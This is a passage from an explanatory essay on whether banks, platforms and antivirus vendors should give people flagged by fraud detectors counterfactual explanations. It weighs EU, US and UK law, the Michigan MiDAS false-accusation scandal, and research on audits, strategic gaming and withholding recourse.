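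Article 23 of the GDPR also allows EU or national law to restrict the right directly, where this is necessary and proportionate to protect other people's rights or to prevent and investigate crime. Such a law must normally ensure that people are told about the restriction, unless telling them would defeat its purpose. A bank customer might therefore get no explanation and not be told that the law allows the bank to withhold it.

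Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to contest automated decisions based on contract or consent. A law may also authorise automated decisions, and the GDPR's preamble lists monitoring and preventing fraud and tax evasion as purposes for doing so. Such a law must contain its own safeguards, so the customer's protection depends on what those safeguards are.

### The AI Act and its exception for financial fraud

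The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation, in *Article 86* (current text from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk). The right applies when a company or authority bases a decision on output from a listed "high-risk" AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

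Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right under Article 86 does not depend on the decision being solely automated, so it could help someone whose account an analyst froze after reading a detector's alarm. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups that had campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. But Article 86 does not mention counterfactuals, and a user might be told that new devices were among the "main elements" of the decision without being told how many would have been acceptable.

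The right depends on the list of high-risk systems, and a bank's fraud detector is generally not on it. The list covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud", as reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*. A borrower rejected by a scoring system would therefore have the right, but a customer whose account a fraud detector froze would not, even though she might lose access to all her money.

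Detectors for other kinds of fraud can be high-risk. According to the Commission's examples on the AI Act Service Desk, a system that looks for signs of fraud in applications for public benefits is high-risk even if a case handler later decides whether the claim is fraudulent, because the flag itself can lead to further scrutiny, delay or suspension. A flag on a bank account can have the same effects.

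Insurance is only partly covered. The law firm William Fry points out that the entry for pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance has no exception for fraud. A pricing system that also helps to detect fraud stays on the list, unless the fraud detection is a separate system with its own purpose. But the Commission's examples exclude systems that check whether a health insurance claim is valid from that entry. So a person may have a right to an explanation when she applies for a policy but not when the insurer questions her claim.

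The examples also include a tool that tells credit applicants how particular answers may affect their chance of approval. It is not high-risk, provided it plays no part in the assessment. A lender could use such a tool to offer customers counterfactuals without adding another high-risk system.

### When the AI Act's right takes effect

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, postponed many of the AI Act's rules but left Article 86 unchanged. Under the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, and the postponement does not name the chapter that contains Article 86.

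However, people probably can't use the right yet. The rules that classify a listed system as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Until then, a company can argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. The Commission consulted on draft classification guidelines between May and July 2026 and has until August 2027 to publish the final version.

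Some people may have to wait longer, because the transitional rules apply the Act to high-risk systems already in use before the December 2027 date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits office that installs a fraud detector in 2027 and makes no significant design changes might therefore not have to explain its flags under the Act until 2030, although the GDPR would still apply.

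The GDPR may change too. The law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the wider legislative package proposes GDPR amendments that were still under negotiation.

### Reasons for blocked posts and accounts

Online services remove posts and suspend accounts far more often than banks freeze money. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a company that stores content for its users to give a statement of reasons when it restricts them for illegal content or a breach of its terms. The duty covers removed and demoted content, stopped payments and closed accounts, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The company must give the facts behind the decision, whether it used automated means, the rule the user broke and the ways to appeal, but it doesn't have to tell the user what small change would have avoided the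 restriction.

The duty does not apply "where the information is deceptive high-volume commercial content". The Act's preamble describes this as content spread by manipulating the service, for instance with bots or fake accounts. Without this exception, spammers would receive thousands of statements and could use each one to test the filter.

Read literally, this exception covers only messages that really are spam. The service therefore owes a statement to an innocent shop that sends many similar messages, even if the detector has flagged it. But the service has only the detector's result when it decides whether to send one. If it treats every flagged message as spam, the shop gets no statement and doesn't learn the ground on which it could complain.

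The Act offers little to a software developer whose program an antivirus product has wrongly flagged. If an app store removes the program, the developer can expect a statement of reasons. But an antivirus product on a customer's computer does not store the program on the developer's behalf, so the duty to give reasons would not normally apply to it. The GDPR does not help a software company either, because it protects people, not companies or files.

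### Credit refusals and suspected crimes

The contrast between lending and fraud is clearest in American law. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Telling her that her score was too low is not enough. The official sample form includes reasons such as "length of employment". Under the official commentary, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so she learns which factors mattered but not what values would have been enough.

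Freezing a deposit account is not a refusal of credit, so this duty does not apply. If the bank has reported the customer's transaction to the authorities as suspicious, federal law also forbids it to tell anyone involved in the transaction about the report. The United Kingdom has a similar offence, called tipping off, punishable by up to two years in prison. These laws protect investigations by prohibiting the disclosure of a report or an investigation. They don't forbid every explanation of a fraud flag, but a cautious bank may prefer to say nothing.

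A ban on tipping off can also keep a bank from explaining its decisions to customers it has not reported. If the bank explained every frozen account except those it had reported, a fraudster who received no explanation could infer that the authorities knew about him. To avoid this, the bank has to send equally uninformative letters to some customers it has not reported, many of whom will be innocent.

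Britain has strengthened the duty to explain account closures. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, banks and payment firms must generally give 90 days' notice before closing an account, with reasons specific enough for the customer to understand the decision. The rules make exceptions where the firm reasonably suspects serious crime or where explaining would be unlawful, for example because it would tip off a suspect. The holder of account B could fall under an exception even though she is innocent, because it depends on what the bank believes about her.

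| Decision | What the person can get | Limits where fraud or evasion is a concern |
|---|---|---|
| Solely automated decision (GDPR) | an explanation, possibly a counterfactual | an authority or court weighs secrecy claims, and other laws can restrict the right |
| Decision based on a high-risk system (AI Act) | the system's role and the main elements | the entry for credit scoring excludes financial-fraud detection |
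| Blocked content or account (Digital Services Act) | a statement of reasons | no statement for deceptive high-volume commercial content |
| Refused credit (US) | the principal reasons | the bank may not reveal that it reported a suspicious transaction |
| Closed bank account (UK) | specific reasons and 90 days' notice | exceptions for suspected serious crime and tipping off |

In most of these laws, the duty to explain is weaker where lawmakers expect people to try to evade detection. But evasion cannot be the only consideration. The AI Act treats systems that detect benefit fraud as high-risk, even though people cheat to get public benefits. People also game credit scores, and American lenders still have to give reasons for refusing credit. Lawmakers seem to have accepted some gaming in these areas because a wrong decision can deprive someone of their livelihood or a home loan.

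### What companies offer in practice

Antivirus companies mostly handle disputes by re-examining the file. Microsoft, for example, lets developers submit a program they think its software has wrongly flagged, and its analysts return a verdict. The developer usually learns the name of the detection and the outcome, but not the smallest change that would have cleared the file. Microsoft also publishes the general criteria by which it classifies software as unwanted. The maker of a borderline toolbar can use these to learn what behavior to change, without finding out which properties of the file the detector measures.

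A developer may have to repeat the process with several companies. VirusTotal, a website that checks files with dozens of antivirus products, does not settle disputes about their verdicts and refers developers to the vendors.

Payment companies tend to ask for evidence about the customer. When PayPal limits an account, it can ask the holder for documents, such as proof of identity, that might get the limit lifted. Under its American user agreement, PayPal may base such decisions on confidential criteria and has no obligation to disclose the details of its risk management. The customer knows what to send, which is a form of recourse, but may never learn why PayPal limited the account.

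A British customer whose bank closes her account can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which may accept evidence from the bank in confidence. The ombudsman can then examine the reason for the closure without telling her all of it. If the bank has also placed a fraud marker against her in the database of Cifas, a fraud-prevention organisation, she can request a copy of the entry. The entry shows which organisation filed the marker and what type of fraud it alleges. The marker can remain for six years and make it hard to open an account elsewhere.

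AI companies have similar problems with their misuse classifiers, which can block a security researcher analysing malware for legitimate reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic both let users with suspended accounts ask a reviewer to reconsider through an online form, but users should not expect to learn which words triggered the classifier. In February 2026 OpenAI also introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals who verify their identity use its models for defensive work with fewer blocks, without having to reword their requests to get them past a classifier.

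None of these procedures routinely gives the user a counterfactual explanation. The companies ask for the item, documents or proof of identity, and then decide again.

### Forty thousand accusations in Michigan

Unexplained fraud flags can do great harm when nobody reviews them properly. In October 2013 Michigan began using a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims. Over nearly two years it accused some 40,000 people. The state later reviewed 22,427 cases that the system had decided without human involvement and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%.

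The state demanded that the people it accused repay their benefits with interest, plus a penalty of four times the amount. It also took money from their wages and tax refunds. In 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action by people it had wrongly accused.

The system sent people questionnaires and treated those who did not reply quickly as having committed fraud. Many never saw the questions because the agency had posted them to online accounts the claimants no longer used. Claimants who sued also complained that the questionnaires did not tell them why the agency suspected them.

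One cause of the false accusations was easy to explain. Employers reported a worker's total pay for each quarter, and the system could spread it evenly across the weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven. The system would assign her about $462 for each of the 13 weeks, so she would seem to have worked while claiming. If the agency had told her that it assumed she earned $462 in each of those seven weeks, she could have answered with her payslips.

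MiDAS used fixed rules, and its errors may be a poor guide to how often a modern bank's detector is wrong. Its victims needed to know what the agency believed about them and to have someone check whether it was true. They had no features to change, since their weekly earnings already entitled them to the benefits. The holder of account B needs something different, because her bank has recorded her devices correctly.

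## Which kinds of recourse help the innocent more than the attacker?

An operator that offers recourse offers it to everyone its detector has flagged, without knowing who is innocent. A useful way to compare procedures is to count how many innocent people each reinstates for every fraudster it lets back in.

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so it flags 900 fraudsters and 9,990 innocent customers. These figures are invented, like all the rates in the calculations below.

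If the bank sends everyone a counterfactual, and both groups act on it equally often, about 11 innocent customers return for every fraudster. Sending them does more good than harm only if a returned fraudster costs less than about 11 times the value of restoring an innocent customer. If staff instead review every flagged account and release 80% of the innocent customers and 5% of the fraudsters, they restore 7,992 innocent customers and 45 fraudsters, which raises the break-even ratio to about 178.

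In general, the break-even ratio is

(share of innocents restored ÷ share of fraudsters restored) × (innocents flagged ÷ fraudsters flagged).

The first factor measures how well the procedure separates the two groups. It is 1 for the letters and 16 for the review. The second factor depends on the detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

| Precision | Innocents flagged per fraudster | Break-even ratio for letters | Break-even ratio for review |
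|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% (the bank above) | 11.1 | 11.1 | 178 |
| 25% | 3 | 3 | 48 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.8 |

Recourse is therefore harder to justify on this calculation when the detector is precise, although each wrongly flagged customer suffers as much as before.

Reviews cost more than letters. If a returned fraudster costs 50 times the value of restoring an innocent customer, then restoring 7,992 innocent customers and returning 45 fraudsters has a net benefit, before review costs, of 7,992 − 45 × 50 = 5,742 times that value. This covers the cost of the 10,890 reviews if each costs less than about half the value of restoring one customer. A bank that counts only the fees it earns from a customer will set that value lower than a customer who cannot pay her rent would.

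### Advice that a fraudster cannot easily follow

A counterfactual can separate innocent customers from fraudsters if only innocent customers can easily make the recommended change. Tan and colleagues' detector relies less on features that are easy to fake, and a bank could choose the features in its letters the same way. Improvement-focused recourse is stricter because it recommends only changes that are likely to alter the true label.

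*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) uses a lending example with three kinds of feature. An applicant can raise her income or fake it, she can earn a credential but not forge it, and she can misreport her assets but not improve them. A lender that recommends only the credential gives a dishonest applicant no instructions for faking. *To Give or Not to Give?* similarly suggests that a bank may limit recourse to people whose features it can easily verify.

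If 60% of innocent customers and 10% of fraudsters could follow such advice, the bank's break-even ratio would be about 67. But these limits also exclude innocent people. A new customer cannot produce a long account history, and the holder of account B has no fraudulent conduct to give up. The fraudster might also use the letter to work out what other accounts would pass, as in model extraction, even if he can't make the change it recommends.

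### Proof and review

A customer who proves her identity or ownership does not have to change her behaviour. The true owner of a stolen account may already have the documents that a thief would need to forge, so this kind of recourse can distinguish the owner from the thief well.

Checking documents works less well if the fraudster opened the account in his own name, because his documents are genuine too. Similarly, a developer can prove that she wrote a flagged program, but that does not show the program is harmless.

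Some innocent people also lack the necessary documents or cannot present them. *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) gives the example of a hospital patient on morphine whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment, and argues that family members or other representatives should be able to seek recourse for such people. At a bank, however, a thief might pose as a representative, so the bank would also need proof of the representative's authority.

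Human review can consider any kind of evidence, but it helps only if the reviewer gets information that the detector did not have. A reviewer who sees only that account B has five new devices and a score of 8 has little reason to overrule the detector, but receipts showing that a family replaced its phones and laptops would give her one.

None of the studies discussed here measured how often reviewers of fraud flags release innocent people or how often they release guilty ones. Michigan's later review of automated fraud findings shows that people can find a great many errors, but it doesn't show how many guilty claimants such a review would release. If the bank's reviewers released 40% of fraudsters instead of 5%, the break-even ratio would fall from 178 to 22.

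Repeated appeals also reduce the separation. If each review is independent and has the same rates, 96% of innocent customers and 9.75% of fraudsters have succeeded after two attempts, so the separation falls from 16 to about 10. After ten attempts, about 40% of fraudsters have succeeded. A bank can reduce this risk by showing reviewers the evidence from earlier appeals. A strict limit on attempts would also reduce it, but would leave some innocent customers with no further recourse.

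### Audits after the change

An operator can also accept a change and later check whether it was genuine. *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies people who choose between misreporting their attributes and really changing them. According to Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's summary, the operator announces an audit policy and a fine to steer people towards real change. Estornell and colleagues worked out the best policies for an operator that maximises its own benefit and for one that maximises recourse. They also found that it can be worth spending part of the audit budget on subsidising honest recourse.

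Ebrahimi and Franceschetti treat audits as a price on faking. The total cost of faking a feature is

cost of the fake + p · Δ,

where p is the probability that an audit detects it and Δ is the difference in value between passing and getting caught. In their example, passing is worth 1 and getting caught is worth −1, so Δ is 2.

| Way to pass | Cost without audits | Cost with 5% detection | Cost with 40% detection |
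|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fake the income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Fake the assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The applicant fakes her assets when the detection rate is 5% and earns the credential when it is 40%. A rate of 20% would be enough to make her earn it, because faking the assets would then cost 0.6, the same as the credential, and people in the model do not fake when the costs are equal.

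If the applicant had no honest way to pass, her only alternative to faking would be giving up. Faking would be worthwhile until her expected loss from it equalled the value of passing, so deterring her would take 40% detection instead of 20%. An honest route can therefore halve the detection rate the operator needs. A malware author has no such route, so audits can only persuade him to stop trying.

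Audits also make mistakes. Suppose all 9,990 innocent customers in the bank example seek release honestly, and an audit is a tenth as likely to wrongly accuse one of them as it is to detect a fake. With 40% detection, audits wrongly accuse about 400 of them. The bank could get the same deterrence with 10% detection by raising Δ from 2 to 8. Audits would then wrongly accuse only about 100 customers, but each would lose four times as much.

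Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that harm rises faster than the penalty Δ, so a few severe punishments do more damage than many mild ones. If harm were proportional to Δ, the total would be the same. They find that an institution that ignores this harm prefers severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts it prefers milder penalties and more detection. Once audits deter faking, further auditing only hurts honest people, and enough of it can discourage them from applying.

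The threat of a severe penalty may also frighten honest customers away from seeking recourse without deterring thieves. In the model, a uniform audit rate deters those who have the most to lose from getting caught. A thief can abandon an account he bought for about $21, while an honest customer may lose her only bank account.

Another difficulty is that these audits detect false claims. If the holder of account A really stops using 2.5 of his new devices, an audit will confirm the change, and he can continue the fraud. To catch him, the bank has to investigate his conduct. That would also help the holder of account B, but the bank could do so before asking her to give up any devices.

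Good audit policies can be hard to find even in theory. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik proved in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) that determining whether any audit policy can make people truthful is #P-hard, even with only two people. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to certain difficult puzzles. They also identified conditions that make the problem manageable when everyone above a threshold qualifies.

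Ebrahimi and Franceschetti found a similar difficulty when people can cheat in several ways and the operator has a fixed inspection budget. Someone who can fake either her income or her assets stops only if the operator audits both closely enough. Choosing the best combination of features to audit is NP-hard. An efficient method exists if the operator's goal is to deter faking and it can buy as much auditing as it wants at a constant price.

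### Giving people less information

In *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (2020), Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez proposed limiting how many different counterfactuals an operator gives out. They were concerned that someone could otherwise reconstruct the whole decision rule by impersonating people with different features.

In their method, the operator chooses a set of at most k counterfactuals that maximises its expected profit after people respond. Each rejected person receives one of them. From those she would find worth the effort, the operator picks the one whose features make her most likely to deserve the favourable decision, even if another would take less effort.

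Finding the best set is NP-hard, so Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez use a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the counterfactual that raises profit most. For a fixed decision rule, it guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible profit, because each new counterfactual adds less profit when the set is already larger. In experiments on lending and credit card data, they report higher profits than several simpler methods achieved.

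The invented detector shows what an operator might gain by sending every flagged customer the same counterfactual. Suppose the bank sends (1, 2), which scores −4. The holder of account A learns of one account that passes, but that account is not on the boundary and does not show him how the detector weighs conduct against devices. If he copies only the number of devices and moves to (3, 2), he scores 2 and the detector flags him again.

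This secrecy hurts the holder of account B. Following the letter means removing three devices, when removing two would have been enough. At a cost of 1 per device, she would have to spend 3. If passing is worth only 2.5 to her, as in the earlier example, she does nothing and stays flagged. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez argue that a more demanding counterfactual can be better for the recipient in the long run, because a borrower who improves more is less likely to default, but this argument does not apply to someone who is already innocent.

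Their method also assumes that people who reach the recommended features become as likely to deserve the favourable decision as others who have them, but a fraudster who only imitates those features does not. It also assumes that each person knows nothing about the decision rule or the counterfactuals that others receive, an assumption that a fraud ring with many accounts could easily violate.

*Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies an operator that keeps its rule secret and recommends actions instead. In Bayesian persuasion, a model from economics, the better-informed party commits in advance to a policy for what to recommend given what it knows. The recipient takes that policy into account and follows a recommendation only if she expects to benefit.

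Harris and colleagues aim to encourage actions that benefit both sides. That may work for a lender and a borrower, but a bank has no such action to recommend to someone who only wants to steal. Their analysis covers linear rules and assumes that the operator knows each person's features and how hard each action would be for them, which a bank is unlikely to know for a thief. The recommendations must also stay private. Harris and colleagues note that someone who sees several people's recommendations may be able to reconstruct the rule.

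### Why an operator may withhold recourse

*To Give or Not to Give?* models what happens when people share advice. A rejected person can follow a recommendation and genuinely improve, or copy the features of someone who passed. People reveal accepted features and recommendations with a fixed probability, for instance on an online forum. Recommendations are especially attractive to copy because they usually lie near the decision boundary.

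The operator gains 1 from each loan that a borrower repays and loses 1 from each default. It wants people to improve but not to copy, so it may withhold some or all recommendations. The experiments used data on law students, incomes and German borrowers, with a 70% chance that each accepted set of features became public. In general, as more people received recommendations, a smaller share improved and a larger share copied.

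Withholding recourse hurts people who would have improved, because they must find a harder honest route or give up, and it can push some of them into copying. The paper reports that these harms fall disproportionately on disadvantaged groups. Small subsidies for improvement could even widen the gap in who improved, because mainly people who already found it easy to improve could use them.

The bank in the opening example has a break-even ratio of about 11, so with the paper's equal weights for a good and a bad approval, it would have no reason to keep its letters secret. A bank that considers a returned fraudster worse than that ratio implies could withhold the letters and still offer review.

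### Recourse combined with cheating detection

*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* models populations of lenders and borrowers who gradually adopt the strategies that have worked best. Lenders can be moderate or strict. Good borrowers, who can repay from the start, may spend money to look even better, while bad borrowers can either improve or fake improvement.

In the paper's main example, a loan is worth 50 to a borrower, improving or looking better costs 5, and faking costs 1. Half the borrowers are good. The simulations start from an even mix of strategies and compare three situations.

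| Situation | What lenders do | What good borrowers do | What bad borrowers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate lenders cannot detect faking | all become strict | pay to look better | fake |
| Moderate lenders detect all faking | all become moderate | nothing | improve |
| Strict lenders offer recourse and detect all faking, while moderate ones cannot detect it | about 65% are strict | pay to look better | improve |

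Recourse with detection thus gets bad borrowers to improve, but good borrowers lose 5 each to prove that they were already good. They are like the holder of account B, who has to give up devices to satisfy the detector. Moderate lenders that can detect faking produce the same improvement without this loss.

From some other starting points, recourse leads to cycles instead. As more lenders become moderate, more bad borrowers fake. Lenders then become stricter, and bad borrowers start improving again. But the stricter lenders are turning away good borrowers, so they relax. The paper also reports that faster retraining can cause faking by unqualified people to prevail.

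The model assumes that strict lenders catch everyone who fakes after receiving recourse. It therefore shows what recourse could achieve alongside perfect checks, but doesn't address whether a bank could build them.

### Is recourse a good in itself?

So far, the comparison has weighed the benefits to innocent customers against the harm from fraudsters. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that recourse also has value whether or not a particular person uses it. They draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of a robust good, one that benefits people across many possible circumstances. A friend, for example, supports you now and would still do so if your luck changed. Similarly, someone with recourse can reverse the harmful decision in front of her and others she might face in future.

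This security lets people plan. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a job, and the job to support a family, so one refusal can upset the whole plan. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a New Jersey study in which 42% of people with suspended driving licences reported losing their jobs, and 45% of those could not find another. They also argue from human dignity, which many philosophers tie to the ability to choose goals and direct one's own life.

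A frozen bank account can disrupt a life in the same way. On this view, it is not enough for staff to release account B once, because the detector may flag it again the next week if it still gives it a score of 8. The bank would have to change the detector or record a lasting correction, but a permanent exemption would help a thief who later took over the account.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, reject what they call the "recourse-first" view, that explanations people can act on are ethically preferable to others. Suppose a lender rejects a 65-year-old mainly because of his age. If it tells him to reduce his debt and earn more, he learns a way to get the loan but not the main reason for the refusal, which he might have contested.

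They also worry that recourse shifts responsibility from the institution to the individual. Suppose a fire spreads quickly through a block of flats because the developer used illegal, flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that their flats would not have burned if they had kept no furniture along the walls and installed fountains instead. The tenants could follow that advice, but it hides the developer's fault.

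Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want explanations to help people understand decisions. They also object that researchers use "recourse" to mean advice on changing one's behaviour, when the ordinary meaning includes disputing a decision. Sullivan and Philippe Verreault-Julien had earlier argued, in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, that recourse is a problem of making recommendations and needs its own ethical standards. They proposed judging recommendations by the capability approach, which focuses on what people are really able to do and be.

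Their criticism is convincing for account B, since advice to use fewer devices leaves the customer to fix the detector's mistake. But an explanation meant to help customers understand a flag would not solve the bank's security problem, because a fraudster who learns just the main reason for the flag knows which feature to change.

### Advice or correction?

A customer wrongly flagged for fraud can reasonably say that the bank should correct its mistake rather than advise her on how to behave. If she follows the advice, she bears the burden of the bank's mistake. Correction is also safer for the bank in this respect, because it depends on her innocence, which is what distinguishes her from a fraudster.

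Venkatasubramanian and Alfano accept part of this argument. They distinguish recourse in the narrow sense, which responds to a decision based on correct and complete data, from an appeal, which corrects faulty or incomplete data. Because an institution may not know which one a person needs, they propose a notice that offers both. It would list the changes that would reverse the decision and tell the recipient whom to contact if her record should already show them. It would also give her a deadline for making any changes she hasn't yet made.

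Such a notice would work if the bank had counted one phone twice. But the holder of account B does have five new devices, so her record should not show three. The bank does not know that her family bought them, so her data may be incomplete, but the proposed notice does not make clear that she can add this information. It would need to let her dispute the accusation of fraud itself, even when every recorded number is correct.

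An innocent person might still prefer advice. A review may take weeks, while she could stop using two devices today. She may also not want to show a stranger her receipts or explain her family's finances. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano point out that changing irrelevant features can be justified when a system is unfair, for example when a Black job applicant changes the name on a CV so that an employer will take it seriously. The applicant does not have to wait for the employer to admit its bias.

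The bank could correct a mistaken flag first and then offer advice, rather than offer advice as a substitute for correction. Once a review had cleared the holder of account B, a counterfactual could help her avoid another flag. With the invented review rates, 7,992 innocent customers and 45 fraudsters would receive advice, compared with 9,990 and 900 if the bank sent it to everyone without waiting for reviews. But any of those 45 fraudsters could still share the letter with others.
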